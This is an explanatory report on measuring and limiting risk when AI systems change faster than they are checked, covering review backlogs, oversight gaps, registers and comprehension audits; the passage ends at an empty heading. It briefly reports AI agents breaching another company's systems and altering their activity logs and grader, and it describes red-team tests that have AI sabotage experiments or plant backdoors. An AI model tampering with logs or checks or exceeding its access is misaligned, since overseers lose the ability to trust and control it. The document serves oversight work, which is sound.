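# Untested operational risk from fast AI deployment: how to measure it and how to limit it

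## How risk builds up when AI is deployed faster than it is tested

Untested operational risk is the expected harm from a live AI system behaving in ways, or meeting conditions, that nobody has tested. It arises at the laboratories that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and at the banks, hospitals, software firms and public bodies that build those models into their own work. Both change their systems often. A laboratory releases a new model and then adjusts it, and a customer connects a new data source one week and lets the system send emails the next. Testing a change takes skilled people, computing power and time, and an organisation can switch the change on before the testing is finished.

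The thing in use is also more than a model. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework for turning test results into deployment decisions, describes it as a configured system: the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and surroundings. Evidence about such a system holds only for the configuration, conditions and period that the testers covered. For a given kind of failure, Srivastava writes the expected loss from each use as a product:

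expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

In a hypothetical example, a customer-service system that issues refunds fails once in 1,000 requests. A spending limit on the server stops nine in ten of these failures, and each one that gets through costs $200. The expected loss is 2 cents a request, or $2,000 a month at 100,000 requests. An engineer then connects a second payment tool that the spending limit does not cover. If every failure now gets through, the expected loss rises to $20,000 a month, but the test report on file still lists it as $2,000.

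The original $2,000 is a known risk. Somebody measured it, so a manager could weigh it against the savings and accept it. The other $18,000 is untested operational risk, which nobody accepted because nobody knew about it. An untested change can also reduce risk without the organisation knowing, as it would have here if the second tool had come with a tighter limit. Srivastava has not validated the framework in practice, and the formula leaves out harm from misuse or from a system working exactly as intended, each of which needs a separate estimate.

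A check here is a test or review whose scope is fixed before it begins. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want the scope fixed because such a review can be finished, whereas the work of understanding a system may never be. They add that a review finished on time can still be wrong.

### Changes that put an earlier test out of date

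A consequential change is a new model, tool, permission, instruction or scale of use that could alter how a live system behaves or what harm it can do.

Replacing the model is the clearest example of how untested risk builds up. A newer version may be less safe than the old one. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), which tested how several commercial models respond to attacks, found that results for the OpenAI versions did not improve in order of release. A pass for one version is therefore weak evidence that the next would pass. The model's supplier may make this change instead of the organisation running the system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI components fit together, points to work tracing how a supplier's changes affect the systems its customers have built on its models.

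New tools and permissions change the damage a failure can cause, as in the refund example, even if the model fails no more often than before. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) addresses this by limiting its safety claim for a coding agent (an AI system that carries out many steps by itself) to one model version, one set of permissions and one scaffold (the software around the model). Changing any of these requires a new evaluation. The paper notes that two existing safety standards, ISO 26262 and UL 4600, impose a similar duty on anyone who modifies a system they cover.

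Changes to an AI system's instructions are easy to overlook because rewording a prompt does not feel like releasing software. *Going Headless?* (2026) describes businesses moving their rules out of governed systems and into prompts, saved tasks and agent instructions, where they are hard to inventory, test or assign to an owner. For example, a new sentence telling a claims assistant to settle small claims quickly could change who gets paid, but it might never go through the firm's release process.

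Wider use can expose faults that testing missed, even if the system has not changed. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 requests. At a million requests a day, it occurs about ten times daily. New groups of users also bring new conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, lists new tasks, new users and a wider operating domain, along with software updates, as reasons to review a system's approval.

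Risk also builds up when agents work unattended for longer. If each step of a task has a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong, independently of the others, a 20-step task has about a 2 per cent chance of containing an error and a 1,000-step task about a 63 per cent chance. Tests on short tasks therefore reveal little about long ones. Over time, an agent also becomes separated from the reason for running it because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, the agent stores the instruction and not the purpose, and it keeps going after the person who set it up has moved on. They cite a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, though it was run for a vendor of control tools and they acknowledge that it is rough.

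Some test results go stale even when nobody deliberately changes the system, which *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls evidence decay. An agent's memory can fill with old assumptions, the documents it retrieves can get worse, or an outside tool can change what its outputs mean. The claim made at release can then stop being true, even though the system never failed a release test. A count of deliberate changes misses this decay, so it is a lower bound on what needs checking.

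*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) examined the effect of out-of-date approvals on agents that choose among candidate programs, by changing the requirements after some programs had been approved. Across 72 paired runs, retesting programs at the point of deployment cut unsafe outcomes by 30.6 percentage points compared with relying on the old approvals, but required 23 per cent more test runs. In most of the unsafe cases, the agent deployed another program even though a new candidate that passed was already available. Retesting did not guarantee safety, because some programs that passed an enlarged set of tests still failed on new combinations of events.

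### How a backlog grows

Suppose a firm makes four consequential changes a month, puts each one live immediately, and can check only three a month. Its review backlog, the number of consequential changes that are live but not yet checked, grows by one a month and reaches 12 after a year. If the firm checks changes in the order they were made, it takes four months to work through those 12 and get a result for the newest. By then the firm has made another 16 changes, so the configuration the testers set out to examine no longer exists.

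Exposure is how much use a system gets, at what stakes and for how long. A crude unit for it is the change-month, which is one unchecked change running for one month. The firm's backlog of unchecked changes rises steadily from zero to 12 over the first year, averaging six, which makes about 72 change-months. After a second year at the same rates, the backlog is 24, the wait for a check is eight months, and the two-year total is 288 change-months, four times the total after one year.

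Clearing a backlog takes more testing capacity than stopping its growth. Suppose the firm raises its capacity to four checks a month at the end of the first year. The backlog stops growing but stays at 12. To clear it within six months, the firm needs six checks a month, four for new changes and two for old ones, and it accumulates another 36 change-months in the process. Checking the newest changes first would make the delays look much shorter, but 12 of the year's 48 changes would never be checked. Change-months also count a reworded prompt and a whole new model equally, although the two are plainly not equivalent.

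The example has a firm that is openly short of capacity. Delay starts to build well before that point, because changes do not arrive on a timetable and some checks take much longer than others. The standard simple model is a queue in which changes arrive at random, a single team takes them in order and the length of each check varies randomly. The average time from a change going live to a finished check is then 1/(capacity − arrivals). With capacity for four checks a month:

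| Changes per month | Average time to a finished check | Average number unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 months | 1 |
| 3 | 1 month | 3 |
| 3.5 | 2 months | 7 |
| 3.8 | 5 months | 19 |
| 3.9 | 10 months | 39 |

Increasing the number of changes by about a quarter, from 3 to 3.8 a month, makes the delay five times as long, even at a firm that can in theory check them all. These are long-run averages. A firm starting with an empty queue would take many years to approach the bottom rows, so the table is better read as a warning about running close to capacity than as a short-term forecast.

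*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) analyses a more general version, built for people reviewing AI-drafted work. The wait before a review starts is the product of a congestion factor, the average length of a review, and a factor for how much reviews vary in length. The table implies a wait of 4.75 months at 3.8 changes a month. If a few very long checks double the variability factor while the average length stays the same, the wait rises to 9.5 months.

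Their model also gives a reason to be cautious about backlog figures. When the queue is long, time spent on one item delays all the others, so a reviewer works most efficiently by examining only the riskier items, and even those less thoroughly. This is a mathematical result about sensible reviewers, not an observation of real ones, but it means that a backlog can hold steady because the checks have become less thorough.

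The problem gets worse as the number of changes grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which designs a review system for AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, shows that when demand for review grows at a compound rate and capacity stays fixed, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of work admitted to review falls towards zero. If the firm's four changes a month doubled every year, its three monthly checks would cover 75 per cent of them at first, 37.5 per cent after one year and under 19 per cent after two.

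### Debt as a name for the problem

Engineers and researchers often describe unfinished work of this sort as debt. The oldest version is technical debt, Ward Cunningham's metaphor for the future rework that shortcuts in software create. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and sorts AI's version of this debt into 31 types. According to the review, the debt can stay hidden until performance degrades or something fails, and shifting data and opaque models make its causes hard to trace.

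Verification debt is a narrower concept. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) defines it, for scientific research, as the validation a contribution still needs before anyone can rely on it. The debt begins only when a later claim or decision rests on an untested idea, so an idea left untested in a notebook creates none. Likewise, an untested software change creates debt once customers are using it, but not while it waits on a test server. In software, the term has a slightly different meaning, which LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) traces to Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer. He argued that people understand code as they write it, whereas a reviewer of machine-written code has to rebuild that understanding afterwards.

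*Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, defines safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs. This is much broader than a backlog of checks, since a developer could check every change and still lack an adequate method. Rosenbacke and colleagues use a term of intermediate scope, review debt, for findings and uncertainties from one model generation that remain unresolved when the developer trains or deploys the next. If a laboratory finishes every check on time but nobody acts on the results, it can have a great deal of review debt with no review backlog.

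The debt metaphor usefully makes postponed work visible, but it misleads in important ways. A borrower knows the sum and the interest rate, but a firm that has not checked a change cannot tell whether it will cost nothing beyond the check itself or far more than the firm is worth. Borrowers also repay their own loans, whereas *Position* points out that the harm from safety debt falls largely on third parties. It adds that closing a gap may mean solving an open scientific problem, and that adversaries can exploit the gap in the meantime. Aiming for zero debt is not sensible either, because exhaustive verification would bring research to a halt, as Celik and Al-Hashimi observe. They ask instead which unresolved items the next decision depends on.

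### Why firms deploy anyway

A firm gains immediately from releasing early, but much of the possible harm comes later and falls on other people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that releasing a month before the check ends earns a firm $2 million and creates an expected harm of $3 million, of which the firm would bear $500,000. Early release leaves the firm $1.5 million better off, but society as a whole, including the firm, is $1 million worse off. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) makes the same point about the race between frontier developers, where a company that neglects safety may win in the short term but harm society in the long term.

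Competition also gives companies a reason to deploy quickly, one that would apply even to a company that cared about everyone's losses equally. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow its own pace but not that of the others, so a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Long-term spending also discourages slowing down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

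*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, September 2026) reported that executives and researchers at AI laboratories were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alex Bores, a New York legislator, was unimpressed and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

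His scepticism seems at least partly fair. A firm might not want to stop because it can't slow its rivals, but that doesn't explain a failure to pay for more checking, which it can do without anyone's agreement. The firm in the earlier example needed only one more check a month to stop its backlog growing. Money may not buy that capacity quickly, though, since skilled testers and computing power are both scarce. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers already get days where they used to get weeks.

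Organisations that use AI but do not build it usually bear more of the harm themselves, through lost customers, action by regulators and repair bills. That should make them more careful, but people still skip checks. LeadDev reports a survey of more than 1,100 developers in which 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, while 48 per cent said they always checked it before committing it (adding it to the shared codebase). The survey came from Sonar, which sells code-verification tools and so has an interest in the result. The pattern is still easy to believe, because skipping a check always saves time and the check might not have found a fault.

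### What delay costs

Waiting also does harm, as Prachi Jain and Sandhya Narayan, who work on security engineering at Netflix, argue in *The Freeze Paradox*, a 2026 QCon San Francisco talk about the habit of halting all software releases after a failure. During a freeze, bugs remain, security patches are delayed, and it may become too late to return to an earlier version. When the freeze ends, all the delayed changes reach the live system at once.

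Twelve changes released at once contain 66 pairs that may never have run together, and if something breaks, any of the 12 could be the cause. When changes are released one at a time, engineers can usually trace a fault to the latest one. Netflix replaced its blanket freezes with controls that depend on how critical each service is and how far a failure would spread.

The lesson applies to AI when the delayed change is a safety fix, or when an old version is known to be worse than the new one. It applies less well when mistakes are permanent. Engineers can withdraw a bad software update, but they cannot undo a break-in like the one in mid-2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people can control an irreversible decision only before it is made.

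Even if governments are right not to pause frontier AI development, that gives a hospital no reason to skip the check on a new triage tool. According to Axios, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told reporters in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters".

A change can often be released in part before it has been fully tested. In the coding-agent scheme described in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, an agent that has changed can keep proposing code while it waits for its new evaluation, but it cannot merge that code into the product. Users keep most of the benefit, and the unchecked agent loses the ability that could do the most damage. Srivastava proposes something similar for the tests themselves, where each piece of evidence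 comes with a list of the parts of the system it depends on. A change then invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed parts, so testers do not have to start over.

### A fast pace is not yet a widening gap

Showing that the gap between AI capability and control is growing takes more evidence than showing that AI changes faster than anyone can test it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) separates the two claims. A timing mismatch exists when the usual interval between consequential changes is shorter than the time needed to assess one and respond. The paper represents a gap as the difference between what AI systems can do and what the people and safeguards around them can control. This gap widens only if capability grows faster than control.

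A firm that changes its system every week but needs four weeks to check each change has a timing mismatch. If four teams work in parallel and keep to schedule, the firm finishes one check a week, and the number of unchecked changes on the live system stays at about four. If the firm holds each change back until its check ends, that number is zero. With only three teams, the backlog grows by about one change every four weeks, even though the pace of change and the length of a check stay the same.

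Knowing whether the gap between capability and control is growing is not enough to tell whether a system is safe. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a widening gap may stay within an acceptable margin for some time, while a constant one may already be dangerous. The four permanently unchecked changes, for example, might be wording tweaks to a help page or new permissions for an agent that moves money. Sienicki and Sienicki also concede that there is no common scale for subtracting control from capability, so their gap is a concept that cannot yet be measured.

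Vadlamani and colleagues make the popular claim that the gap between technological progress and the means of monitoring and auditing it "continues to widen", but they give no measurement of it. They may well be right, since the incentives they describe would produce that result. To show it, someone would have to use formal measures to track changes, finished checks and the stakes involved at the same organisation over a long enough period.

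## Measuring how far checking has fallen behind

An organisation cannot count its unchecked changes until it knows which systems it is running, so any measure starts from a register of the AI systems and agents in live use. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register for agents in which each one has a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's own words, no more permissions than that purpose needs, and an expiry date on which it stops unless someone renews it. A separate monitoring system records what each agent does, because an agent may falsify its own record. In mid-2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI altered both their activity logs and the program that graded them.

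To measure delay, the register also needs the dates of the last consequential change and the last check. An invented firm's register on 1 December might look like this:

| System | Owner | Purpose | Permissions | Last change | Last check | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant | M. Osei | Settle refund requests under $200 | Read orders, pay refunds | 20 Nov | 3 Oct | 31 Jan |
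| Claims summariser | L. Brandt | Summarise claim files for staff | Read claim files | 2 Sept | 15 Sept | 1 Mar |
| Coding agent | R. Iyer | Propose fixes to the website | Read code, propose changes | 28 Nov | Never | 31 Dec |

The refund assistant and the coding agent are both running with unchecked changes, but the dates give only a minimum count. The firm should log every change, not just the latest, because if the refund assistant has changed three times since 3 October, it adds three to the backlog. Each check also needs a version number as well as a date. The claims summariser looks up to date, but its testers may have started in August and examined the old version.

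A register filled only from the firm's code-release system will miss changes that arrive by other routes. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a software blog post, describes a nearly six-hour outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025. A change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which made a bot-detection file too large for the software to handle. The defect was already in the code, but no code change triggered it.

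Forgotten agents are another gap. In a rough vendor survey cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, only one organisation in five had a process for retiring agents. Giving each agent in the register an expiry date helps because the agent then stops by default. A firm can find unlisted agents by searching its billing records and access logs for AI services and counting those missing from the register.

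### Two clocks and a completion rule

Rosenbacke and colleagues want two numbers published for every new generation of model at frontier laboratories. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose scope it fixed beforehand. A laboratory could publish both now, but it would be measuring them itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues would eventually have an outside supervisor measure them.

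Comparing the time it takes to build a model with the time it takes to check it can mislead, because a laboratory may build several models at once. Suppose a laboratory takes 120 days to build a model and 45 days to check it, and releases a model every 30 days because it has four in progress at a time. Checking takes well under half as long as building, but every 90 days the laboratory releases three models while its one review team finishes two reviews, so the backlog grows by one model. If the first release is on day 0, the model released on day 360 waits 225 days for a finished review, and the laboratory releases seven more models in that time.

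Build time plays no part in that calculation. The backlog depends on the review workload:

review workload = time to check ÷ (days between releases × number of review teams)

In this example the ratio is 45 ÷ (30 × 1), or 1.5, and any value above 1 means the backlog keeps growing. A second team would reduce it to 0.75. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that comparing the clocks gives only a warning sign, since a good review could reasonably take longer than training. They rely instead on a completion rule, published in advance, listing what the laboratory must finish before its next consequential step. It might require certain evaluations, a review of serious incidents, and a decision to resolve or explicitly accept each known uncertainty. If the rule barred any release while more than one earlier model awaited review, the laboratory in the example would soon have to slow to one release every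 45 days or hire a second team.

Build time affects review debt, the findings still unresolved when the next generation goes into training or use. Suppose the laboratory hires enough reviewers to start each review on release day. Findings about the model released on day 0 arrive on day 45. By then one successor has been released and four more are in training. The laboratory can still hold back those four, but it can't apply the findings from the start of training until the model it begins on day 60.

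Rosenbacke and colleagues give no formula for review debt. A simple version would count the findings still open when the next training run begins. If a review produced 20 findings, and the laboratory fixed 12, accepted five in writing and left three open, the debt would be three. A laboratory could bring the debt to zero by accepting every finding, so it should report accepted findings separately, with the severity of each and the name of the person who accepted it.

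The measure should also count findings that reviewers wrote down, rather than infer debt from how busy people are. *When Post-Anchor Metrics Fail* (2026) tested inference from activity in open-source software, treating bursts of tests and repairs after a major design change as a sign of work the change had left undone. Two people examined 100 such cases and found only three postponed obligations. Their agreement was moderate, but a metric with so few true cases would mostly direct a firm to ordinary maintenance.

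A laboratory could most easily shorten its checking time by checking less. It could also start timing the build late, define completion narrowly, or have people who did not understand the system sign off the review. To counter this, Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the supervisor keep raw timestamps, audit a sample of decisions and publish any change to the counting rules. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

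A firm also has to time its real checks, because it cannot estimate how long they take from the amount of material. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that a short AI answer may rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess.

### The measurability gap

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the tasks AI can do cheaply with the tasks people can afford to check. The model describes a whole economy, but a firm can apply the same definitions to its own work.

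A task is worth automating if the cost of having AI do it, c_A, is below w, the cost of a person. It is affordable to verify if the cost of a human check, c_H, is below B, the most the organisation will pay for one. From these come five quantities:

- m_A = share of tasks worth automating (c_A < w)
- m_H = share of tasks affordable to verify (c_H < B)
- s_v = share of tasks that meet both conditions
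- measurability gap = m_A − m_H
- unverified deployment zone = m_A − s_v

Suppose an insurer has ten tasks that each cost $40 for a person to do, and it will spend up to $15 checking each one. The costs are invented.

| Task | AI cost | Cost to check | Worth automating? | Affordable to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort incoming post | $1 | $2 | Yes | Yes |
| Fill in standard forms | $2 | $4 | Yes | Yes |
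| Draft routine letters | $3 | $5 | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise claim files | $4 | $10 | Yes | Yes |
| Advise on policy wording | $10 | $45 | Yes | No |
| Estimate long-term injury costs | $12 | $90 | Yes | No |
| Look for fraud | $15 | $60 | Yes | No |
| Photograph damaged cars | $150 | $5 | No | Yes |
| Inspect damaged roofs | $200 | $10 | No | Yes |
| Settle disputes in person | $300 | $80 | No | No |

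Of ten tasks, seven are worth automating and the insurer can afford to check six, so the measurability gap is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Only four tasks meet both conditions. That leaves three tasks that the insurer has a reason to automate but cannot afford to check, so the unverified deployment zone is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

For a firm today, the zone is a better measure than the gap. The gap understates the problem because it counts the insurer's ability to check car photographs and roof inspections, which people do anyway. If someone found a cheap way to check in-person settlements, the gap would fall to zero, but the same three tasks would still be risky. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative and that the zone drives the risk. They still use the gap as a summary because the two measures converge as AI becomes cheap enough to do everything, at which point both would be 0.4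 for the insurer.

Their formula for the cost of checking shows why the zone can grow even when the AI stays the same:

cost to check = wage × time until the truth emerges ÷ human experience

Injury costs are expensive to verify because the true figure may take years to emerge, but an expert can often spot a bad estimate without waiting. People build the experience to do this partly through routine work, which AI takes over first. If the insurer's stock of experience halved and wages stayed the same, every checking cost would double. Checking a claim summary would cost $20, above the $15 budget, and the zone would grow from 0.3 to 0.4.

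The quantities are hard to observe. Nobody knows what it costs to check a fraud detector properly until someone has tried, and the cost depends on how thorough the check has to be. Experience has no agreed unit. The formulas also weight every task equally, although one might run a million times a day and another once a month. A more serious problem for a manager is that they count what a firm could afford to check rather than what it does check, so a firm that checked nothing could have a zone of zero.

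Using AI to verify AI can lower the measured cost of checking and raise the measured verifiable share, but a checker with the same blind spots as the system it examines will miss the same errors. Catalini and colleagues call the result "false confidence".

Their model does include a limit on deployment. They estimate the harmful unverified output as (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L, where τ is how closely the agents follow what people intend, from 0 to 1, and L is the amount of agent work. Here s_v covers only the tasks the firm has automated, so it is 4/7 for the insurer. With τ at 0.9 and a tolerance of 200 harmful units a month, the insurer could run at most 200 ÷ (0.1 × 3/7), or about 4,670 units of agent work. With τ at 0.8, the limit halves. Since nobody can measure τ to within 0.1, the formula is more useful for showing what the limit depends on than for setting one.

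### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that AI companies using AI to do their research could collect from their own records, surveys and experiments. The paper defines oversight as understanding that work and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. The oversight gap is the oversight needed minus the oversight achieved. A company with plenty of reviewers may still have a gap if it leaves work unreviewed to save time or money. There is no unit for "oversight needed", and people disagree about how much is right, so Chan and colleagues track changes in it without setting an absolute level.

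One of their 14 metrics is directly relevant to the gap. The company takes a random sample of AI-generated outputs, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each output, it records the kind of human review, how much AI assisted, any defects, their severity and when they were found. It then reports the share of outputs with defects and the time to discovery, broken down by severity. If defects become more frequent while the level of review stays the same, the AI's work probably needs more oversight.

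These figures are easy to misread:

- **Volume.** If the defect rate falls from 5 per cent to 4 per cent while output doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 items, the number of defects still rises from 50 to 80.
- **Detection.** Testing and review are how companies find defects, so a company that cuts back on both may report fewer of them.
- **Age.** Suppose half of all serious defects surface within a month and the rest take a year. A report written after three months will miss half the defects and put the time to discovery at under a month. Counting only defects found within 90 days of release, for every batch, makes the comparison fair.
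- **Selection.** Reviewers often concentrate on the riskiest changes. Reviewed work can then have more defects than unreviewed work even though the reviews help.

Chan and colleagues rate this metric as taking companies the most effort to track. Easier starting points are a survey of how AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, software that records how researchers spend their time, and a list of the actions AI may take without human approval. The permission list fits well in a register. These don't measure the gap itself, and an hour logged as review may have involved very little attention.

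They also suggest a controlled test in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert backdoors, then counts how many attempts its oversight systems catch. The test measures whether the company could catch an attack, but not whether its models would attempt one unprompted. Outsiders would depend on the company for most of this information. Chan and colleagues list several metrics that governments could collect confidentially, but they do not include the defect metric.

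*The Checking Problem* (2026) examined AI tools for regulated firms and found that when a tool gives no confidence signal, reviewers must check everything it produces because they have no basis for skipping any of it. When the tools had to cite sources and state their confidence, the share needing review fell to 49 per cent, and errors stayed within the permitted level in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tools also verify their own work lowered the share to 44 per cent, but it took 2.3 times as long and errors exceeded the permitted level.

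The same work found that calculations made with hindsight understate the review burden by a factor of about 2.7. Reviewers do not know in advance which outputs are wrong, so a firm that plans its review team around last year's known errors will probably hire too few people.

### Comprehension audits

Defect rates become available late, and they do not show when a company should stop. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) makes both criticisms of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. It proposes testing whether the people responsible for AI-built work understand it, and pausing the work if they do not.

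Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic described Claude as leading 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026. "Leading" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves it. They point out that a person can do this without understanding the result.

Independent auditors first choose a contribution, such as a new training method, a dataset or a finished experiment, and study its code, records and results without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice so that staff have little time to cram. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes and resembles an oral thesis defence. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

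The team must show that it thoroughly understands the design, the software's behaviour and the process that led to it, and that it knows the findings and their analysis well. It does not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody fully can. No one person needs to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer each important question.

The threshold is a grade: pass, conditional pass (the team must fill certain gaps) or fail. One critical gap in knowledge is enough to fail. If a team fails, the laboratory must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release systems and must withdraw affected releases. If the meeting is overdue, the same restrictions apply until it takes place. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay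 in force during the appeal. The process protects individuals from discipline, so they have less reason to bluff.

Auditors cannot examine everything, so Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits would probably reveal a widespread problem. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n audits is 1 − (1 − f)^n. A 99 per cent chance requires 17 audits if f is 25 per cent and 90 audits if f is 5 per cent.

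This assumes that an audit always exposes poor understanding. If audits expose it only half the time, a true failure rate of 25 per cent looks like 12.5 per cent, and the number of audits needed for a 99 per cent chance rises from 17 to 35. Even with perfect audits, 17 passes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 16 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

No laboratory has yet piloted the scheme, and Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading criteria as immature. The larger limitation is that understanding a system does not make it safe. A team could explain every part of an agent without ever testing how it behaves with a new permission. Understanding would be inadequate as the only measure, but it covers something that the clocks and defect counts leave out.

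A full audit by outside experts is probably excessive for organisations that buy their AI. They can still use its central idea by choosing a few recent changes at random and asking the responsible staff to explain, without AI, what each one does, how it could fail and how to reverse it.

### How much software goes unreviewed

The best data on unchecked changes come from ordinary software work. Developers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before anyone merges them into the shared code. Pull requests leave dated records that researchers can count. However, a review is a weaker safeguard than a full check of an AI system, and many code changes are not consequential.

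Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* found a 31.3 per cent rise in pull requests merged without review by a person or an AI, a figure that is often repeated. The report draws on two years of records from the work systems of 22,000 developers, and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

That is a relative increase, and Faros gives no starting level. If 10 per cent of changes went unreviewed before, about 13 per cent do now, but if 40 per cent did, more than 52 per cent do now. It is also unclear whether Faros counted the number of unreviewed changes or their share of the total. If it counted the number, part of the rise comes from developers making more changes, since merged pull requests per developer went up by 16.2 per cent.

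The comparison cannot show that AI caused the increase, because other things also changed at these firms over the two years. Faros reported only metrics with a statistically significant link to AI use, so it left out any that showed no effect. Faros also has a commercial interest, since its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes its product as a way to observe and govern AI coding.

paddo also reports a June 2026 survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. Of 200 engineering leaders, 94 per cent rated AI-written code as better than human code at the time of review, yet 78 per cent reported more live incidents that they could trace to it. As paddo notes, neither New Relic nor Faros linked individual reviewed changes to later failures.

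Independent studies of open-source projects give a less alarming picture. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of merged changes written by AI agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the level for human-written changes, about 14 per cent. But for 40.1 per cent of the agents' changes, the only person to examine them was the developer who had assigned the agent the work. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

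The choice of projects affects the measured share of unreviewed work just as much. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4 per cent of 33,596 pull requests by agents. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 28.9 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 34.5 per cent of the people's had no recorded review, so agents' work was slightly more likely to have one.

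Many of those reviews came only from other AI systems. In the same projects, humans reviewed about 30 per cent of agents' pull requests and 31 per cent of people's. The similarity is partly superficial, because about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2 per cent on people's work. Someone may also have checked a pull request without leaving a record.

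People also trust their own changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared about 2,000 pull requests in five projects where the same maintainers handled work by agents and people. Among pull requests without third-party approval, 61 per cent of those from people were merged anyway, against 12 per cent of those from agents. Given the approval rates, roughly 29 per cent of all human pull requests were merged without third-party approval, compared with about 8 per cent of all agent pull requests. A firm that monitors only its agents' changes could miss most of its unreviewed code.

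Reviews may also be getting less thorough. Bodkin and colleagues studied AI projects at 224 organisations and found that the share of non-AI pull requests reviewed by a human stayed at about 80 per cent between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46 per cent of their earlier level for non-AI pull requests and to 36 per cent for those with signs of AI use. The review rate fell below 30 per cent for accounts that submit changes in bulk through automation.

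Comments per line may have fallen because the same amount of human attention was spread over far more code. The median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code by the end of the period, so the total number of comments may have held steady or risen.

It is also unclear whether review by AI should count as checking. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that developers merged 45.2 per cent of pull requests reviewed only by AI, against 68.4 per cent of those reviewed only by people. It also examined 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that developers had closed. In about 60 per cent of them, at most 30 per cent of the review comments were useful. People may have ignored some of the AI-reviewed pull requests for reasons unrelated to the reviewer, so merge rates are a poor test of review quality. Until better evidence exists, a firm should record human and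 AI reviews separately.

### Gaming and missing thresholds

Once a number affects a release date or a bonus, people have a reason to improve the number instead of the checking. A team can count 12 bundled changes as one, label a new permission as minor, or renew every agent on the register without looking at any. Someone outside the team should therefore re-examine a sample of the changes it labelled minor.

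Pairing each measure of speed with a measure of quality also helps, because a firm that tracks only delay can mistake worse checking for an improvement. For example, a firm might cut its average check from ten days to six. If testers secretly plant 20 faults before the change and 20 after it, and reviewers catch 18 the first time and 11 the second, the firm gained speed mainly by checking less well.

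The measures also differ in how early they give warning. The review workload can rise above 1 before any backlog appears, while a defect rate rises only after faulty work is in use and someone has noticed. The early signs are less conclusive. Bodkin and colleagues caution that review figures, whether stable or worsening, do not prove whether good understanding remains or has been lost.

None of the proposals derives a stopping point from evidence about harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues leave the completion rule to each laboratory at first, and Chan and colleagues set no limits. Faros suggests as a rule of thumb that review is not keeping pace if incidents per merged change have more than doubled since a firm expanded its use of AI, but it gives no basis for that threshold. A firm therefore has to set its own triggers, and should do so before it sees the results.

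### A scorecard

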